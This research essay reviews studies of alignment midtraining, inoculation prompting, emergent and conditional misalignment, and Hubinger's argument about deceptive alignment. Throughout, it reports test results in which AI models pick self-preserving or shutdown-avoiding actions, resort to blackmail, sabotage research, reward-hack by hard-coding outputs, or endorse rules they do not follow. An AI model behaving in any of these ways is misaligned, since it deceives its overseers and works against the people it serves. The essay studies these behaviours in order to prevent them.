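The first model trained on ordinary text. The second trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes decisions. The AIs choose well in the third model's documents and badly in the fourth's.

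The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action would help the AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown. Some questions came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like theirs. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

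| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did much more than removing the existing discussion. The documents about misaligned AIs changed only the answers to questions they matched. The model was trained on roughly 2,800 synthetic documents about scenarios similar to each article question, so the textbook questions are the better test of generalization. But they also ask the model to choose between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent.

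Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models on the same data, about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a system message told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on the misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. One suggested explanation is that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that is familiar with it. If so, a document's effect before post-training does not reliably predict its effect afterwards.

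Some models received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others only in a final stage that made up about 1% of training. Among the base models, those that received the documents in the final stage showed larger effects, even though they trained on only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Recent examples can similarly have more influence when a model learns facts.

After post-training, late documents no longer had an advantage. The misalignment rate was 13.2% with aligned documents throughout training and 15.2% with aligned documents only at the end. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the two-point gap doesn't establish which timing is better. The similar rates do suggest that developers can get most of the effect by adding aligned documents at the end, without starting pretraining again.

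### A replication with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, trained another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and left a third unchanged. It then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. This later training included none of the safety examples that might have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

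The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, but their scores were closer together. On seven other chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models' averages did not differ significantly on tests of agents, such as whether a model secretly breaks rules or cheats on impossible coding tasks. Further reinforcement learning improved scores on all but one of the chat tests, and it had a larger effect than the documents did on topics they didn't cover.

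OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which could explain why even the misaligned ones sometimes helped. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the only reason the effect faded, because the documents still made a clear difference on the questions closest to them after the same reasoning training. How close a test was to the documents seems to have mattered too.

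### Values that fade under later training

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because it gets little attention in existing safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that linked concern for welfare with good outcomes. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions and compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table gives scores on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, graded by a language model.

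| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Most of the documents' advantage disappeared in the first 2,500 examples. After that, the gap closed because the other model's score rose, not because the document-trained model's score fell. Both models had also trained on pro-animal material, so the final tie doesn't mean the value had disappeared. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents still showed more compassion toward humans after ordinary fine-tuning than one trained on documents about urban density.

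It is also unclear how much of the initial lead came from the document format, because the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because of the order of training. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started before any instruction training. But in another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, which started from the base version of Llama, ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion there too, so order can't be the whole explanation. Their few thousand documents may simply have had a weaker effect than the hundreds of millions of tokens Tice and colleagues used.

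### Why the results differ

Anthropic got better results than OpenAI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large, carefully made set of such documents reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. They also report that such improvements persisted through reinforcement learning.

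The five studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Effect on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reasons for the model's intended behavior | Examples that fit those reasons | Large |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs facing high-stakes choices | General chat and safety examples | Large, in a two-choice format |
| OpenAI | AIs facing high-stakes choices | Reasoning tasks, no safety examples | Little or none |
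| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion for animals | General chat examples | Large at first, then much smaller |
| Kutasov and colleagues | The model's constitution and stories | Chat examples and reinforcement learning | Large, and reported to last |

A value learned from documents may last better when later training gives the model occasions to act on it, which would explain most of the results in the table. The cheese transcripts and the conversations that Li and colleagues used against agentic misalignment provided such occasions, but OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks mostly didn't. The kind of document may also matter, since the model can learn more about how to behave from a description of its own character than from a story about some other AI.

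Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training more systematically. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter based on fairness or by always picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one of these two motives. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice.

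When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese result. After the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

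A simple calculation shows why so few examples can matter so much. The 8,028 ambiguous assignments fit both motives equally well, so they provide no evidence for either. Suppose a profit-seeking model gives each of the other 164 choices a probability of 90%, and a charter-following model gives it 10%. Together, those examples favor the profit motive by

$$164\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 360$$

in log-odds. An ideal Bayesian learner would need an overwhelming prior preference for the charter to ignore that. Real training isn't Bayesian, but the comparison suggests thinking of the documents as a tie-breaker, which loses its influence once the examples are no longer tied.

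The two versions of the charter model were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could recall the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so asking them about their values would not have revealed that one now mostly did not follow it when assigning crews.

The charter documents also helped to a limited extent with rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 19% of the time without charter documents and 53% of the time with them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them.

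The effect of charter documents also depended on the later training method. In Gemma 4, they increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written-out reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

These experiments use simple invented tasks and mostly one training run per condition, and the researchers expect frontier developers to have better methods. Even so, the experiments help reconcile the other results. Documents can determine how a model generalizes from ambiguous examples, but they can also have little effect when later training favors different behavior.

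### Tying a trait to a removable instruction

Developers sometimes want to keep one trait in the training data from generalizing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from this data. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered new prompts in English, often still in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

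In the inoculation prompting experiments, the training answers were the same in every run, and only the text before them changed. Inoculation prompting is therefore the closest of the methods in this area to a pipeline change, similar to adding a source label to a web page. It isn't purely a pipeline change, because the instruction also specifies which trait to expect.

The method also works on values. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this in three datasets by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. The models still learned the narrow behaviors, including writing insecure code.

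Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They studied reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected output. They tried four wordings of a training prompt requesting this cheating, and two of them left the model better at writing correct programs than before training.

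### Why inoculation works

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The penalty for the choice of language is then $-\ln 0.01\approx 4.6$ without the instruction and $-\ln 0.95\approx 0.05$ with it.

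Their controls support this. An instruction that mentioned writing code, but not the errors in it, failed to prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. This worked less well with an assistant called Alice who wrote in capitals. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training generally suppressed it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases.

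Their fifth case doesn't fit so well. None of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in the model's answers. Or the model may have learned to cheat but associated cheating with the instruction, so it cheated less once the instruction was removed.

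A third possible explanation is that the training and test prompts simply differed, but unrelated instructions worked much worse, so this difference can't account for most of the effect.

If the trait is tied to its context, it should return when a prompt resembles that context, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that it does. Models that had seemed safe after inoculation behaved badly again when given the original instruction. Harmless instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning, could also bring the behavior back. Training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers with reasoning, reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

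*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal activity before answering is closer to its activity under the inoculation instruction. Comparing internal activity predicted a prompt's effect better than comparing the texts alone.

These results favor the removable-context explanation, but they don't rule out reduced surprise. Even when training puts little pressure on a model to change everywhere, the model may still change in the one context where the trait keeps appearing.

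### Hidden values and new contexts

A value can also become tied to a context without an added instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do when bored on a fishing trip, but never when the question was about a road trip.

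GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. With a system message that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25%. Models fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations could also look safe until a prompt resembled the code.

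When compassion for animals seems to fade after later chat training, the training might have suppressed it only in ordinary conversation and left it intact in contexts like the original documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's scores are consistent with both this and real forgetting. Testing the model with prompts written in the style of the institutional reports it trained on could help show which occurred.

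Good behavior can depend on context. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research in a test scenario when it was named Claude than when it had another name. They think the other names made the model fall back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including from science fiction.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better context before post-training. They added a new token to the vocabulary of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about the new token. According to these documents, AIs may behave unsafely when the token is present but remain safe otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system message,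 and tested the model without it.

A model midtrained on documents covering several kinds of unsafe behavior gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without any of this preparation. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. This model still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning answers, such as writing in German. The same system messages didn't help without the earlier documents, so the token worked because midtraining had given it a meaning.

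This is good evidence that documents from one training stage can control what generalizes from another. It was less successful as a safety method. The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training context brought misalignment back even without the token. An ordinary inoculation instruction was simpler and worked at least as well.

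### What else the documents teach

Documents about values also have a style, and a model can learn that style along with the value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated their documents with three language models, using the same templates for each. The model trained on documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7% on the animal test, compared with 38.4% for the one trained on documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for the one trained on documents from Grok-4-Fast. The three sets of documents may have differed in content as well as style, and each score comes from a single training run.

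Kutasov and colleagues found that the way training answers explained a choice had a large effect on misalignment. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an assistant passed up an unethical shortcut, much like the scenarios used to test for misalignment. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When they generated answers with more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well, despite being less like the test.

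Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on both documents and chat examples to give it a set of positive traits. The tests included users with escalating delusions, pressure to break rules, and an auditor that tried over five turns to make the model violate a trait. Chat examples improved the results on all four safety tests. Documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the examples. However, the team spent weeks without a positive result, and early versions damaged the model's other abilities.

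Some early models could list the intended traits without showing them reliably in conversation, like the models that endorsed the charter but chose the cheapest crew. The team also found that training examples meant to teach the model to clarify vague requests made it ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they made a clarifying question a better prediction than an answer.

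Google DeepMind had a language model scan batches of training examples for recurring habits. One habit was opening answers with sympathy for the user's feelings, which the team suspected of encouraging delusions. When they removed the examples with such openings and retrained the model, sympathetic openings fell from 26% to 20% of answers. The model was no less likely to confirm a delusion, however, so the examples had taught the model a habit of style without measurably affecting the value the team was worried about. The report is informal, and the team did not test most of its practical advice separately.

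## Does the vision result carry over to values?

The argument that cutting, packing or rewriting text affects a model's values still depends largely on a comparison with image recognition. A short exchange between two alignment researchers shows why that comparison is appealing and how easily it leads people to treat different experiments as the same.

### Color, shape and texture

In the edited talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) considers models that behave well in training only so that they can keep a different goal. During training, such a model behaves exactly like one that shares its developers' goals. Hubinger argues that inductive bias therefore determines which of the two results from training.

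The talk illustrates this with an example from Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. Either color or form alone is enough to classify the training images perfectly. According to Hubinger, when networks are then tested on the same shapes with the colors swapped, they always classify by color, because gradient descent finds that solution more easily.

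In the comments on the talk, Alex Turner replied that "this is more about data". Turner wrote that networks classify by texture because random crops are generally so small that no shape persists during training, while each class has a persistent texture. Turner expected that if crops left more of the image intact, networks would reliably learn to use shape, as people do. Turner added that a vision system modeled on primate vision had also relied on texture, which is evidence against convolution being the cause.

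Hubinger answered that it isn't meaningful to say whether data or inductive bias matters more, because a system could learn essentially any algorithm if only one of them were fixed.

Hubinger and Turner were discussing different experiments. In the color example, as Hubinger describes it, every image shows both color and form, so Turner's point about crops doesn't apply. A preference for color over form also doesn't explain a preference for texture.

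The two positions are compatible. If software randomly recolored each training image in the color example, color would no longer predict the class, and even a network that learns color more easily would have to use form. The result would depend on both the data and the inductive bias. Researchers can still ask how much behavior changes when they vary one and hold the other fixed, as Hermann and colleagues did for texture.

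### From crops to values in four premises

Turner's comment was only about images. An argument that reaches the values of language models needs four premises:

1. Augmentation largely explains why image networks rely on texture.
2. It does so because texture stays constant across the augmented views and shape doesn't.
3. Text pipelines likewise decide which regularities stay constant across views.
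4. Language models learn values as regularities of this kind.

If all four premises hold, the pipeline should have a substantial effect on which values a model learns. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, but the vision result would no longer be good evidence for it.

### Does augmentation explain the use of texture?

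Turner's claim about more natural crops is too strong, because all four networks in the crop experiments still favored texture with center crops. Blur, noise and color distortion helped move one of them to a preference for shape, but this shows only that augmentation can override a preference for texture, not that a lack of augmentation caused it.

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the preference comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation won't fix it. This is hard to reconcile with how far the preference shifted in the same architecture when only the training changed. However, Kayyam may be right that augmentation has a limit, since it could shift the preference a long way without ever producing human-like shape recognition.

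The texture result is also a poor guide to language models if architecture is its main cause. Kayyam calls for designs that integrate information across the whole image, and attention already connects distant tokens directly, so a weakness of convolution might have no counterpart in text. But replacing convolution with attention hardly changed shape bias in the earlier experiments, which makes a purely architectural explanation less likely.

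The evidence does support the weaker premise that augmentation can substantially change which cue a network uses without any change to the network's design. That is a good reason to test data pipelines for language models, but not to assume they are the main influence on which behaviors generalize.

### Is constancy the reason?

Shape may be an unreliable cue even without crops. The Register (2019) quotes a researcher suggesting that texture might be the easiest solution for a CNN, because an object's shape is much bigger and changes a lot with viewpoint. A leopard has a different outline from the front than from the side, but the same spots.

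This explanation still relies on constancy, but the texture stays constant across different photos of leopards, not just across crops of one photo. To change that, engineers would need different photos, which is a content choice. Constancy across photos would also explain why center crops left most of the texture preference in place. The equivalent in text would be a pattern that authors keep constant in their work, however the pipeline cuts it.

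A capable model can also use both cues. In the two-cue calculation, the best learner used the outline when it was visible and the fur when it wasn't. Turner has since argued against treating inductive bias as a tie-breaker, using the example of a network that steers a mouse through a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. Going to the corner itself would have earned less than the full reward for going to the cheese, because the cheese was often elsewhere in the block.

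The mouse did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. If training simply chose among the policies with the highest reward, the mouse should always have gone to the cheese. Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, each of which becomes more active in particular situations, such as near the cheese or the corner.

Something similar seems to happen in vision, where networks that classify by texture still contain information about shape. If the same is true of values, the pipeline might affect how strongly a model acts on a value, or in which situations, without determining whether the model learns it.

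A cue's constancy could also matter only because it makes the cue useful more often. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review evidence that networks first learn the patterns that account for the most variation in their data. For example, small language models learned which words follow each other before they learned to match nested brackets. Cropping photos so that an object's outline is hidden half the time means the outline helps with fewer predictions, but removing half of the photos with a clear outline would also do that. If only frequency matters, the pipeline still matters, but developers could get much the same effect by adding or removing examples.

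### Does a text pipeline create enough views?

The comparison with crops is weak for pretraining because most web pages appear only once and no engineer chooses how other documents on the same subject differ.

The analogy is stronger for the small collections of documents that developers use to teach values. These documents are often synthetic, and the same rule or kind of scenario can appear in thousands of them. Whoever writes the generation prompts decides what varies between documents, much as an engineer sets the size of an image crop. If every document shows a calm assistant in an office turning down a bribe, the office and the calm tone stay constant along with the refusal.

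Such choices can matter a lot for facts, since shuffling the sentences in the invented biographies changed which cue the model used to recall each fact. In an equivalent test for values, researchers would teach models the same decisions with the same reasons, vary only the wording, setting and order, and then measure what the models do in new situations. The value experiments described so far didn't isolate the effects of these features.

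Another consideration, from Hubinger's talk, is how much the result of training depends on the path it takes. If the dependence is strong, two models that fit the data equally well can end up with different solutions because of what they learned early in training. Hubinger's evidence for strong dependence includes copies of BERT, an early language model, that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. If the dependence is weak, training always arrives at roughly the same simple solution, as when networks that fail at an arithmetic task for a long time eventually learn the exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly toward weak dependence.

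If the dependence is weak, the order of documents should matter little. Cuts and rewrites could still matter, because they change the sequences the model trains on.

### Can a value stay constant without a surface form?

Small image crops can preserve a leopard's spots because a network can detect them in a patch a few pixels wide. No rule for cutting text could preserve honesty in the same way, because honesty has no comparable surface pattern. Admitting a mistake, giving an unwelcome diagnosis and refusing to backdate a contract can all be honest acts, but passages about them may share hardly any words.

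But models do learn patterns this abstract. Qureshi describes work on emergent misalignment by Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI. After small changes to their training data, models suggested stealing cargo from ships and put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party. In one study, the change was a tiny amount of bad code, which has no obvious connection to a guest list. Evans thinks the model is most likely playing the role of someone whose outlook fits sabotaging code.

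This answers the objection, but it also means that cutting and packing text may affect values less than cropping images affects a vision model's use of shape. A crop can remove a leopard's outline, but a model can probably infer a role from many clues spread through a text, and a cut removes only some of them. Values may be more sensitive to choices that change all the clues in the same direction, such as having a single language model rewrite a whole collection.

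### When both solutions pass every test

The vision result suggests that varying an unwanted cue in training can keep a model from relying on it. Hubinger describes a case where this should work. An agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a gold coin. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin around in training would separate the two goals.

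Hubinger's main concern is a model that varied training examples wouldn't rule out. A deceptively aligned model understands what its developers want and does it throughout training, so it would fetch the coin wherever they put it. In the formula for the log-odds of two solutions, the term for the difference in fit would stay at zero however varied the examples were, so the odds would depend only on the difference in complexity.

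Hubinger expects that difference to favor deception. An aligned model needs a goal that matches the complicated thing its developers want, while almost any simple long-term goal gives a deceptive model a reason to behave well in training.

Robert Kirk objected in the comments that a deceptive model must also represent what its developers want, or it couldn't imitate an aligned one. An aligned model could use the same representation as its goal, so it might be no more complex than the deceptive model. Complexity in the formula also depends on the data, so the pipeline could still matter. Hubinger accepts that a training objective with the right built-in preferences could solve the problem, but thinks its proponents must first answer the argument that training favors deception by default.

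Even if Hubinger is right, varied data can break accidental associations like the one between the coin and the edge of the screen. Such data would be most useful early in training, before a model has learned enough about its situation to behave deceptively.

### What reinforcement learning leaves open

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so how the pipeline cut or packed web pages no longer matters directly. If this stage determines a model's values, comparisons with cropping are mostly irrelevant. OpenAI's test of alignment documents gives this objection some support, because on topics the documents didn't cover, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did.

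How much reinforcement learning overrides depends on what the reward distinguishes. Suppose a model completes a task honestly with probability $p$ and cheats otherwise, with rewards $R_h$ for honesty and $R_c$ for cheating. If a single score controls the choice, with $p$ as its logistic function, the average update to that score under the simplest method is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(R_h-R_c)$$

When honest work and cheating earn the same reward, the average update is zero, and the model's preference stays where earlier training left it. When cheating earns more, training pushes the model toward cheating, but only weakly at first if cheating is rare. If the probability of honest work is $p=0.99$, the push is about 25 times weaker than at $p=0.5$. Earlier stages can therefore influence the outcome even when the reward favors cheating, although enough reinforcement learning would override that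 influence.

In real models, choices share parameters rather than each having a separate score, so a reward in one setting can change behavior in another, as OpenAI found with the goblins. Even if honesty and cheating earn equal reward on one task, training on other tasks may make the model favor one over the other.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see less of a contrast between reinforcement learning and data, because they count reinforcement learning from human feedback, instruction tuning and several other alignment methods as ways of changing the effective data distribution. This view supports the general claim that data shape a model's values. It gives much weaker support to the claim about how a pipeline presents a fixed set of documents. That presentation may matter mainly for behaviors that the reward does not determine.

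### Looser comparisons

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also link data to values, but their argument doesn't rely on image crops. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, in which engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get a particular product. AI developers similarly control the data, the network and the training procedure, but they can't predict the exact properties of the result. The researchers argue that data shape a model's internal structure, that this structure determines how the model generalizes, and that developers need to understand both links to align powerful models.

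This position could be right even if all four premises were wrong. It also includes the risk, which the texture result doesn't illustrate, that a simple, misaligned solution could dominate for part of training even though an aligned one fits the data better. Because the position is so general, it doesn't predict the effect of a particular way of packing or cutting documents.

A post on the forum LessWrong that proposes broadening the training sets used for alignment compares ethical judgment with recognizing forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines might recognize one with four, but is quite likely to fail on two or six. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is much further from anything the network has learned. According to the post, training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well if given control of the world is in roughly the same category.

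The author, who used to build neural networks as models of the brain, proposes training on more kinds of high-stakes decisions and varying details that shouldn't affect them, such as context and length. Varying the details is a form of augmentation, while adding decisions changes the content. The author calls the analogy to object recognition loose, since alignment should draw on much richer representations.

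It is also harder to know what to vary in text than with forks, where the number of tines is an obvious choice. In the discussion below the post, neither the author nor the readers could say how to identify the relevant dimensions of text. The author gives the example that a model may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can tell. If developers can check every training example, both concepts fit the data equally well, and paraphrasing the examples won't separate them.

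One reader believed that Anthropic had already tried this kind of training with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it had made the model more aware of being evaluated. If so, the scenarios may have varied in many ways but all looked like tests.
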